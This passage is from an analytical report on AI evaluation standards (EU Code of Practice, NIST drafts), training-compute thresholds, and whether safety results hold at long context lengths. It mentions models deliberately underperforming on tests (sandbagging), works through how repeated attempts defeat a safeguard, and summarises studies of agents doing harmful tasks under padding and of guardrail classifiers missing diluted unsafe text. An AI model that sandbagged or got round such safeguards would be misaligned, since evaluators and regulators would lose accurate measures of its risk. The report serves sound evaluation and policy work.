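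These figures probably understate the benefit in the crashes the test imitates. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), federal records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the comparison covered all frontal crashes. If small-overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and all the benefit came in those crashes, a 12 per cent reduction in deaths overall would mean a 48 per cent reduction in small-overlap deaths. This is only a rough illustration, because stronger cabins and better airbags may help in other crashes too.

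Teoh and Monfort adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the type and weight of the vehicle, and the number of vehicles in the crash. But they could not assign drivers to cars at random, and a manufacturer that redesigns a car for a crash test may improve other things at the same time. Both worked for IIHS. They left out the passenger's side because the passenger seat is so often empty.

### Physical effects and manufacturers' choices

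The earthquake study is the clearer case of finding a missing variable in advance. Chandramohan and colleagues measured the effect of duration without any building having to collapse, and they could repeat the experiment with 146 pairs of traces. IIHS learned about small-overlap crashes from people's injuries, but it found the weak passenger sides by testing a condition that its own rating left out.

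Earthquakes don't change in response to building codes the way car designs change in response to crash tests, so Chandramohan and colleagues could study earthquake duration without considering anyone's incentives. But their results can't show whether designers have saved money on features that matter only in long earthquakes. A study of that would have to compare real designs, as IIHS did when it crashed cars on the untested side.

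Choosing which side of a car to test at random can remove some of the manufacturer's incentive to favour one side. IIHS already did this in its roof-strength test, so manufacturers had to strengthen both sides of the roof. Random selection would not have exposed weak protection in the back seat, though. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* describes this gap in the 40 per cent test, which for years had a dummy only in the driver's seat. Manufacturers added better belts and airbags in the front but often not in the back, and in many real crashes people in the back seat were hurt more severely than those in front.

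## Which variables do AI rules and evaluation standards specify now?

Carmakers strengthened the parts of a car that crash tests covered. AI developers may respond to standards in the same way, so it matters which test conditions the standards specify. Three documents from 2025 and 2026 show how standards writers treat the variables in an evaluation configuration.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models should assess *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof.

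NIST, the successor to the bureau that proposed the American load factors in 1980, published a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft offers voluntary practices for *automated benchmarks*, which are sets of questions or tasks that software scores. Three outside accounts describe parts of the draft: *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University; *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by The Box Commons, a small organisation; and Smith's trade-press report, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026).

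The July 2026 document, *Best Practice*, is guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

### Seven variables in three documents

In the table, "required" means required of companies that have signed the EU Code. "Recommended" means a voluntary document advises evaluators to do it, and "mentioned" means a document raises the variable without clearly telling anyone to test or report it. The quotations in the NIST column come from the three outside accounts. A dash in that column means neither those accounts nor NIST's announcement discusses the variable, though the draft may still cover it.

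| Variable | EU Code | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Network document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mentioned, as a possible trigger for tests: "time, training compute, development stages" | – | Absent |
| Context length | Absent | – | Mentioned, as something that varies by provider: "context lengths, quantisation" |
| Tool access | Required, to match expected use: "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" | Mentioned, for internet access: "a particularly consequential decision" | Mentioned: "disabling internet access where not essential" |
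| Scaffold | Required, in the same clause as tools | Mentioned: "agent scaffolding as an evaluation protocol setting" | Mentioned, as out of scope: "scaffolding design" |
| Inference budget | Required: "adequate compute budgets" | Mentioned: "agent budget controls (tokens, time, cost)" | Recommended: "report reasoning effort settings alongside results" |
| Safeguards on or off | Required both ways: "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited" | – | Recommended: "document whether model safeguards are enabled or disabled" |
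| Number of trials | Mentioned, as one sign of a sound test: "re-running model evaluations multiple times" | Mentioned: "Number of trials per test item" | Recommended: "run multiple trials per item" |

Training compute has only a small role here, although the AI Act uses it to help decide which models these duties cover. Under the Code, developers choose the points at which they run extra, lighter tests, and must justify their choice. They can define these points by an amount of training compute or in several other ways.

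### The EU Code's contextual principle

The Code covers models, not the products that other companies build with them. But its "Principle of Contextual Risk Assessment and Mitigation" extends the assessment, as far as a developer can reasonably foresee, to the architecture of the system around the model, other software that may include the model, and "the computing resources available at inference time", meaning when people use the model. A developer therefore has little room to argue that tools and scaffolds are someone else's concern.

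The Code's reason is that these things change a model's effects, for example by making its safeguards more or less effective. Suppose a safeguard has a 99 per cent chance of blocking each attempt to get a dangerous answer, independently of the other attempts. Someone who can make only one attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. Someone with enough computing power for 500 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The refusal rate is 99 per cent in both cases, so the two situations would count as equally safe under a standard that specified only the refusal rate.

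The principle is part of the Code's introductory text, which guides how people interpret the rest. The specific duties are in the numbered measures and the appendices.

### What signatories have to test

Appendix 3 requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation. They must minimise the risk that a test understates what the model can do, either because testers set up the test badly or because the model deliberately underperforms (*sandbagging*). The Code suggests adjusting the computation available during the test, the scaffold, tools and prompts, and giving the model extra training.

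It also sets two minimum requirements. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario. If a criminal group could plausibly write its own scaffold and use ten million tokens on an attack, a test with a basic scaffold and one million tokens does not meet this requirement. Testing must also match the model's expected use, including the systems the developer plans to put it in and any existing uses of similar models that the developer knows about.

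This rule would work better for the office assistant described earlier. If the assistant's maker were a signatory and expected customers to connect it to email, the maker would have to test it with an email account or an equivalent.

The Code also requires developers to give testers enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Testers need that version because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Developers must test the safeguards too, including against people who try to get round them. Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well, but a developer that searches early and can't find qualified ones may proceed without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty.

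These are mostly performance-based rules. The Code gives no minimum number of tokens, list of tools or number of trials. Its figures for evaluations mostly concern procedure, such as the 20 business days it treats as suitable for most evaluations. Leaving out technical minimums avoids writing today's scaffolds into a rule that may outlast them, but it leaves room for argument about what counts as state of the art.

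Under the Code, developers must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements in the model's capabilities after the test, and people defeating the safeguards. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and doesn't prescribe a way to calculate it, whereas structural engineers can calculate their margins from measured strengths and loads.

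The clause doesn't name context length either. A developer that knows its customers will load 300-page files arguably has to test the model with files that long, because testing must match expected use. But the developer could also provide the right tools and scaffold, test only with short documents and claim to have followed the clause.

A model can skip the independent tests if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. To qualify, it must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference in its design, tools or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The comparison is sensible for a slightly smaller version of an existing model, but two models with equal scores on short questions may behave differently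 in long contexts. A new model that differed in this way would lose the exemption only if the developer already knew of the difference or could have foreseen it.

### Testing a variable or only reporting it

A duty to report a variable is much weaker than a duty to test it. An evaluator can satisfy a reporting rule by writing "tools: none". A careful buyer could tell from that line that the office assistant was not tested with email, but no one would know what the assistant does with an email account. A duty to test the assistant with email would require the evaluator to find out.

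Reporting, though, takes little effort and doesn't depend on a committee having picked the right variables. The Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of a model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider and all the relevant settings. A researcher could later use these logs to work out how long the context was in each test, even if no one had listed context length as a variable. The researcher could not learn from them how the model behaves at lengths that no one tried.

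Samwald and colleagues combine the two duties. A developer normally has to send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, before putting a model on the market. The report must explain how the developer ran each relevant evaluation and elicited the model's abilities, compare scores across test settings, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for safety would no longer hold. The lifeboat table included no such written limits for its "10,000 and upwards" entry.

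The developer must update the report if it has good reason to think that something has seriously weakened that case. The Code's examples include "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed model. A rule like this could have prompted the bridge committee to reconsider its limit on lorry length when hauliers switched to denser goods. The Box Commons criticised the NIST draft for giving no guidance on how often to repeat an evaluation or what should prompt a new one.

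The public sees much less than the AI Office. Developers must publish a summary of the report only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must include a high-level description of the results and safeguards, but it need not give the token budget or the scaffold. A company choosing between two models may therefore be unable to tell whether their developers tested them under similar conditions.

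### Scaffolds and budgets as settings

According to The Box Commons, the NIST draft treats the scaffold as a *protocol setting*, one of the choices an evaluator makes about how to run a test. The draft also covers limits on tokens, time and cost, and *stopping conditions* for open-ended tasks. An *agent*, a model that uses tools to work through a task in steps, may keep trying indefinitely, so the evaluator has to decide when an attempt has failed. An agent that would have found the answer after two hours scores zero if the evaluator stops it after one hour.

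The Princeton researchers report that the draft emphasises documenting such settings. Documenting the scaffold makes clear that a score applies to the model and scaffold together. But documentation alone doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing a weak scaffold and describing it accurately.

Smith lists comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and cost control among the draft's principles for choosing settings. These aims can conflict. Giving every model the same scaffold makes scores easier to compare, but may put some models at a disadvantage. Giving each model the scaffold its customers use is more realistic, but a higher score may then reflect a better scaffold rather than a better model. The Network recommends always scoring answers the same way, and deciding how far to standardise everything else based on the test's purpose.

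Turning off internet access during a test can protect a capability score but remove a variable that matters for safety. A model that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers there, which makes its score meaningless as a measure of ability. Smith reports that NIST's draft treats access as a consequential choice for this reason, and the Network suggests turning it off unless the test needs it. However, many products give their models internet access, which lets a model send data out or read a malicious web page. An evaluator can address both concerns by running separate tests, or by building an imitation internet that contains no answers.

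NIST took comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026, and the Network's document still cited the initial draft that July. In August NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, with comments open until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. A hospital and a bank could therefore test different variables, which makes sense if they face different risks. But each would have to work out for itself which variables matter, and their results might not be comparable.

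### What the Network leaves to other documents

The Network's document does not cover tests of agents or of safeguards. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft and other guides, because such tests raise extra questions about scaffolds and about the *sandboxes*, or isolated environments, where agents run. The Network focused on automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. This is a reasonable way to keep a guide short, but an evaluator who followed only this guide would get little help with tools or scaffolds. Even the office assistant's test on requests for fraud would be out of scope, because the Network counts refusal tests as safeguard tests.

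The document mentions context length only as something that may vary between companies that offer the same model. One provider may offer a shorter context window, or store the model's numbers less precisely (*quantisation*) to save money. The Network advises evaluators to record the provider and any details they know about how it runs the model. It also advises them to try a few questions first and investigate if the results are far from published scores.

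That check is meant to catch a model that performs worse than it should. The safety concern with the office assistant was instead that the model might behave differently when it reads a long file, even if the provider serves it perfectly. A few short questions would not reveal this. They might not even reveal a reduced context window, because a question of a few dozen tokens fits easily into either the full window or the reduced one.

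For the inference budget, the document focuses on *reasoning effort*, a setting on many models that controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Under its guidance, evaluators should report the setting and choose a level that suits the test's purpose. The Network considers the effect of larger token budgets more relevant to agents and leaves the details to other guidance.

The Network also gives advice on elicitation. Evaluators who adjust prompts and settings on the same questions they use for the final score may find ones that suit only those questions. As a starting point, the Network suggests exploring with two to five questions, adjusting the settings on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

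This makes the test fairer but less precise. If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 3 percentage points with 200 questions, but more than 6 if the evaluator keeps only 50 of them for the final score. The Network notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that it is still unclear which practices evaluators with little money should prioritise.

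Automation can also favour some variables over others. The Network warns that evaluators who want automatic scoring may come to rely on proxies that software can easily score, much as the lifeboat rules used a boat's volume.

### The Princeton group's objection

The Princeton researchers supported the NIST draft's structure but objected that it centres on accuracy, quoting its introduction's statement that it "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities". They wanted NIST to give equal weight to reliability, by which they mean whether an agent behaves consistently, keeps working despite small changes, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. Their experiments had convinced them that these qualities can lag behind accuracy.

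The number of trials illustrates the disagreement. According to the Princeton comment, the draft presents it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft also identifies two sources of variation in a score: the choice of tasks, and the model's tendency to respond differently each time. For n tasks with k trials each, the variance of the average score is roughly

B/n + W/(nk)

where B is how much the chance of success varies from task to task, and W is how much results vary when the model repeats the same task. More trials reduce only the W term.

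Two agents could each have an average success rate of 70 per cent on a set of 100 tasks. Agent A always completes the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30, while Agent B has a 70 per cent chance of completing each task. With one trial per task, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points for both. With five trials per task, the standard error falls to 2.0 points for B but stays at 4.6 for A, because repeating A's tasks provides no new information about its average.

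Five trials of each task would show that the agents are very different, though an evaluator interested only in the average might reasonably decide that the extra trials aren't worth the money. A completes 70 tasks every time. B completes only about 17 all five times, but completes nearly all 100 at least once. An office could use A safely by keeping it away from the 30 tasks it fails, but could not predict when B would fail. If the tasks were break-ins to computer systems, B would be more dangerous, because a criminal can try again.

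This is a good reason to require repeated trials in tests that support a safety decision, but less of a reason to require them in every benchmark, since five trials cost about five times as much as one. The draft does note that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness, and that high-stakes assessments may look at best or worst cases. In a companion report, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to illustrate a statistical method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

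The Princeton researchers recommend that evaluators vary the number of trials and also reword instructions, change data formats and introduce faults such as timeouts, to see whether an agent's performance holds up. They do not list context length among the conditions to vary.

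## Is training compute a good enough number for AI rules?

The strictest tests in the EU's Code of Practice are for models with systemic risk, and the AI Act uses training compute to help identify them. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so could pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains that the developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

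American rules have used a figure ten times higher. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 combines the same figure with a revenue test to decide which companies must meet its transparency rules. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶.

The EU figure dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and governments. According to MLex, France and Germany want a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio support a revision that would also let developers rebut the presumption.

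The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of it among the year's priorities. But the Commission appears not to have changed it by late November 2026. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the rules tied to the number by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

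### How to count the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

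Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half of California's.

A regulator can check the result against the hardware. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips in a training run typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of their peak. At 40 per cent, the run would have taken about 67 days, which is plausible because large training runs usually last two to four months. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error of that size would not move Llama across either threshold.

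Deciding which operations to count is harder. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and its introductory text includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Erben and colleagues would normally exclude that compute because developers can reuse the same data to train other models.

They also discuss a developer that trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combines them into one. The combined model's training compute could be counted as 10²⁶ FLOP, or as 10²⁵ if only the largest component counts. They recommend counting only the largest component because it is practical, but acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

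### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the best-known defence of these thresholds in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for finding general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, people can count it, developers know it early and outsiders can verify it.

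Training compute has a well-established correlation with a model's basic skill, predicting the next token. Among 231 language models, those trained with more compute generally predicted better. Compute correlates less strongly with performance on any particular task. But it also helps make models capable, so a developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model, unless it finds a more efficient method.

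Companies plan expensive training runs in advance, so they can calculate roughly how much compute they will use before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would know a few weeks before the main run that the run would pass the threshold. A regulator can use that time to prepare an evaluation.

Cloud companies could help verify training compute, because they can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design. In Europe, this is still more of a possibility than a working system. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the authority to obtain cloud companies' records. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties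 depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold mostly spares small companies. A revenue test does this too, but it says less about the model.

Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and say regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. They say it should trigger notification and closer evaluation, and the results should inform the safeguards. Heim also co-wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, so the two papers are not independent endorsements.

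### How capability can rise without much more training compute

When the EU drafted the AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute went into *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text, according to an article by the research organisation Epoch AI and staff from Google DeepMind. (Google is subject to these rules.) Training compute was a good guide to capability partly because developers all used it in much the same way. Similarly, the bridge committee's limit on lorry length worked only while lorries carried the usual load per metre.

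Developers also use *reasoning training*, which rewards a model for working through problems in steps. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built on the same base model with reasoning training added. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. The added training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The comparison and the compute estimate both rest on guesses about unpublished details. O1-high also had more time to think before answering, so training alone did not produce the whole gain.

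R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, scored 10 per cent on a mathematics competition when its reasoning training began and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. That training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A compute threshold counts both but gives every operation the same weight, so a model just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may be much more capable than the models the EU had in mind when it chose that number.

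The advantage may shrink as companies spend more on reasoning training. Ord notes that xAI's Grok 4 used about 10²⁶ FLOP after pre-training without a clear jump in performance, but he considers this inconclusive.

*Distillation* is a larger problem for measuring training compute. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and can acquire much of its ability with far less compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. According to Epoch AI, most rules count only the student's own training. If a teacher takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its student takes 5 × 10²⁴, the student is at half the EU threshold even though its teacher is well above it.

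The filter may not have caught the teacher already. Ord points out that the EU threshold leads to oversight only when a developer places a model on the European market. A company could therefore keep the teacher for its own use and sell only the student.

Tools and extra inference compute can also make a model more capable after training. A coding assistant that can run programs and search files can do more than the same model without those tools, although the training compute is identical. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the AI Act treats autonomy and access to tools as influences on systemic risk, but neither adds to the number of training operations.

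Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. If that held over four tenfold increases, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 81 to 10,000 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP. In practice, the gains often level off after a few such increases, and few people could afford to run a model this way for everyday work. But someone seeking help with a biological weapon might need it for only a few tasks.

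### GPT-5 and the cost of a missed model

GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, but Epoch estimated in September 2025 that it had taken less compute to train. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI does not publish these amounts. If the estimate is right, ranking the two models by training compute would place the less capable one higher.

However, a threshold doesn't have to rank models correctly. A threshold below both models' training compute covers both, while one between the two amounts covers GPT-4.5 but misses GPT-5. So the estimate is a better argument against a high threshold than against thresholds in general.

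Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 of 60 models are dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers 40 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, while a threshold of 10²⁶ covers 12, including 6. If each assessment costs €2 million, the higher threshold saves €56 million but misses three more dangerous models. The saving is worthwhile only if the expected harm from each of those three is below about €19 million. Defenders of a high threshold therefore can't justify it just by showing that most of the models it excludes are harmless.

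They can reasonably reply that a regulator with enough staff for 15 thorough evaluations might do 40 superficial ones instead and miss dangerous models as a result. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how many evaluations the regulator can do well.

Whether training compute is a good enough number also depends on what the threshold is for. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. If the amount halves every year, a capability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁵, the EU threshold, in two years and less after that. A regulator that wants to catch every model with that capability must therefore keep lowering the threshold, while one that wants to watch only the most advanced models will usually have to raise it, because the largest training runs keep growing.

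The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the second aim, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid stays just as dangerous when a more capable model is released. The danger falls only if defences improve, which Erben and colleagues consider possible for some risks.

The Commission can designate models below the threshold, a power meant to cover the gap. A scientific panel appointed in June 2026 can help by alerting it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. But someone has to notice a model before the Commission can designate it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February, in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, that the Commission had also given lower priority to writing criteria for designation.

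### What could replace the threshold, and at what cost

Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on *capability triggers*. Regulators would test what a model can do with a large inference budget, and apply the strict rules if it can do something dangerous. This could catch reasoning models and distilled models even if training them took little compute. He thinks the AI Act's power of designation would allow this, but that SB 53 would not.

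The drawback of testing is that somebody has to test many harmless models to find the dangerous ones, and can do so only after training. The result also depends on how the test is set up. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to use a weak scaffold or a small budget, but it can't easily make a training run look smaller if the regulator has the cloud company's records.

*Developer-level thresholds* apply to companies instead of individual models. SB 53 already partly does this by placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company-wide rule could cover models used only inside the company, and officials wouldn't have to decide which computing operations belong to which model. However, revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with few customers could distil a dangerous model, while a large company that makes only modest models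 would face unnecessary paperwork.

Regulators could also consider inference compute. Ord describes a rule that would cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, if they were trained to use large inference budgets. He warns that this would add complexity and make the threshold less clear. Counting the inference compute itself would be harder still, because customers choose much of it after release and can spread the work across many data centres.

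A threshold that moves automatically would at least stay current. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, or reviewing it twice a year. If the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. But developers would find it harder to plan, and a model could fall outside the rules without becoming any safer, because a competitor had trained a bigger one.

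The more promising approach is to keep a low compute threshold but make the first step cheap. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and run a short set of capability tests, and only models that scored high would need a full evaluation. In the 60-model example, most of the 31 harmless models above 10²⁵ would then cost far less than €2 million each to clear.

This would still miss a distilled model trained with very little compute. A rule could cover any model distilled from one above the threshold, but would be hard to enforce. Erben and colleagues note that auditors have trouble telling whether a dataset contains text written by a model, let alone which model wrote it.

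## Do AI safety results hold when the context gets longer?

A developer fixes a model's training compute before release, but the context length varies with each use. The office assistant described earlier passed its safety test on questions of a few dozen tokens, then read a contract file of well over a hundred thousand tokens. To study this kind of change, researchers rerun a safety test with extra text, known as *padding*, around each request.

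### Harmful tasks in a long context

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents will carry out harmful multi-step tasks, such as fraud or disinformation. The tools are simulated, so the agents' actions have no effect outside the test. The public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, each in four versions, for a total of 176 samples. A judge model decides whether the agent refused, and a scoring guide gives marks for progress, such as calling the right tools in the right order. Benign tasks test whether the agent can still do ordinary work.

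To isolate the effect of length, Hadeliya and colleagues used only the easiest version of each task in their main runs, which included step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, text on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks.

With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5 per cent to about 40 per cent at 200,000 tokens, while Grok 4 Fast's fell. GPT-5 refused very often at every length. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often as the context grew to 50,000 tokens, then more often as it neared the model's limit.

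Hadeliya and colleagues report two of these results inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that Grok's rate fell from about 80 per cent to 10 per cent, but in the results section they write that it halved, which would leave it near 40 per cent. They also list DeepSeek's context window as 128,000 tokens but report results for it with 200,000 tokens of padding, so it's unclear how much of that text the model received.

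The type and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction and lowest when it was other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok did better with padding before the task than after it, perhaps because the instructions were then closer to the work. Two tests of the same model at 100,000 tokens can therefore give different results.

### Refusing a task or failing to do it

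In long contexts, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its starting value, but its score on benign tasks also fell, from 80 to 40 per cent. The drop on harmful tasks therefore doesn't show that the model became more cautious.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. If an agent earns nothing on tasks it refuses, then

score = (1 − r) × q

where r is the refusal rate and q is the average score on the tasks it attempts. A rise in r from 0.05 to 0.40 would by itself cut the harmful score by 37 per cent. To bring it down to a third, q must also have fallen, to about 53 per cent of its original value. That is close to the halving on benign tasks, so the agent seems to have become about half as good at its work whether or not the work was harmful. (The calculation is only approximate because agents could earn some marks before refusing.)

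Some of the extra refusals may also have come from confusion. Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that something other than safety training had triggered them. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, while its abilities continued to decline. That is hard to explain if length simply made the model more careful.

Grok, by contrast, refused less at long context lengths, but its score on benign tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its score on harmful tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000. An evaluator who looked only at refusal rates would have concluded that GPT-4.1-nano became safer and Grok more dangerous, when both had mainly become less capable. The protection from lower capability may not last, since a later model that handles long contexts better could also do the harmful tasks.

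A refusal can also come too late. In a small share of cases, the agent refused only after using at least one tool, and for Grok this share grew with longer padding. The refusal rate counts these cases the same as immediate refusals.

The confusion between refusal and lost ability is clearest on harmless questions, which give a model no safety reason to refuse. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave models an invented encyclopaedia of star systems, guilds and creatures, and asked them to confirm facts that were wrong. A typical question gave the wrong diameter for a star. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 0 per cent of these questions when given 2,000 tokens of text, and 90 per cent when given 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 15 per cent at 2,000 tokens and 79 per cent at 512,000.

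Some models also became much worse at finding facts in the longest texts. With 128,000 tokens of plain text, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 38 per cent of simple factual questions correctly. Even at such lengths, the five models rarely agreed with a false statement, and none made up an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts missing from the text. But Eliav points out that a model that declines everything would also get a perfect score on those questions. A safety test has the same weakness if it counts every non-answer as a success. Matched benign tasks can detect this weakness.

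### Related documents and longer ones

Padding is an artificial way to lengthen a context, since people usually give a model documents relevant to their request. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,543 cases, each pairing a risky request with web documents on the same subject. The documents averaged 5,424 words. Of the 16 models tested, only the two Claude 3.5 models responded safely in more than 55 per cent of cases.

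Lu and colleagues then gave each of the 16 models the requests without the documents. Every model did worse with the documents, and a good score on the requests alone did not predict a good score with documents. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, ranked second of the eight open models on the requests alone and seventh with documents.

The two scores are not directly comparable, though. When the prompt included documents, Lu and colleagues ran each case twice, once with the request first and once with it last, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. The short requests needed only one safe response. Even if the documents had no effect, a model with a safety rate of p on single responses would pass two independent runs with probability p², which is shown in the middle column below.

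| Model | Safe on the request alone | Expected if two runs must both be safe | Safe with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

The scoring rule could explain up to three-quarters of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku but less than a third for Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures are probably too high, because two runs of the same case tend to agree more often than independent runs would.

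Lu and colleagues also tried to separate length from content. They paired 400 requests with random words, unrelated documents or related documents, all of the same length. All four models were least safe with the related documents. They then took 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of documents and cut them to different lengths, keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The safety rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fell sharply over the first 500 words and hardly changed after that. Those of two Llama models kept falling as the text got longer.

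For GPT-4o, most of the apparent effect of length came from a few paragraphs of related material. A test with random padding could miss the effect of that material even at 200,000 tokens.

### Classifiers that miss a diluted passage

Besides relying on the model to refuse, many products use a *guardrail classifier*, a separate model that flags unsafe prompts or responses. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 of these classifiers, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, giving 15 sets of results. They placed a short unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words.

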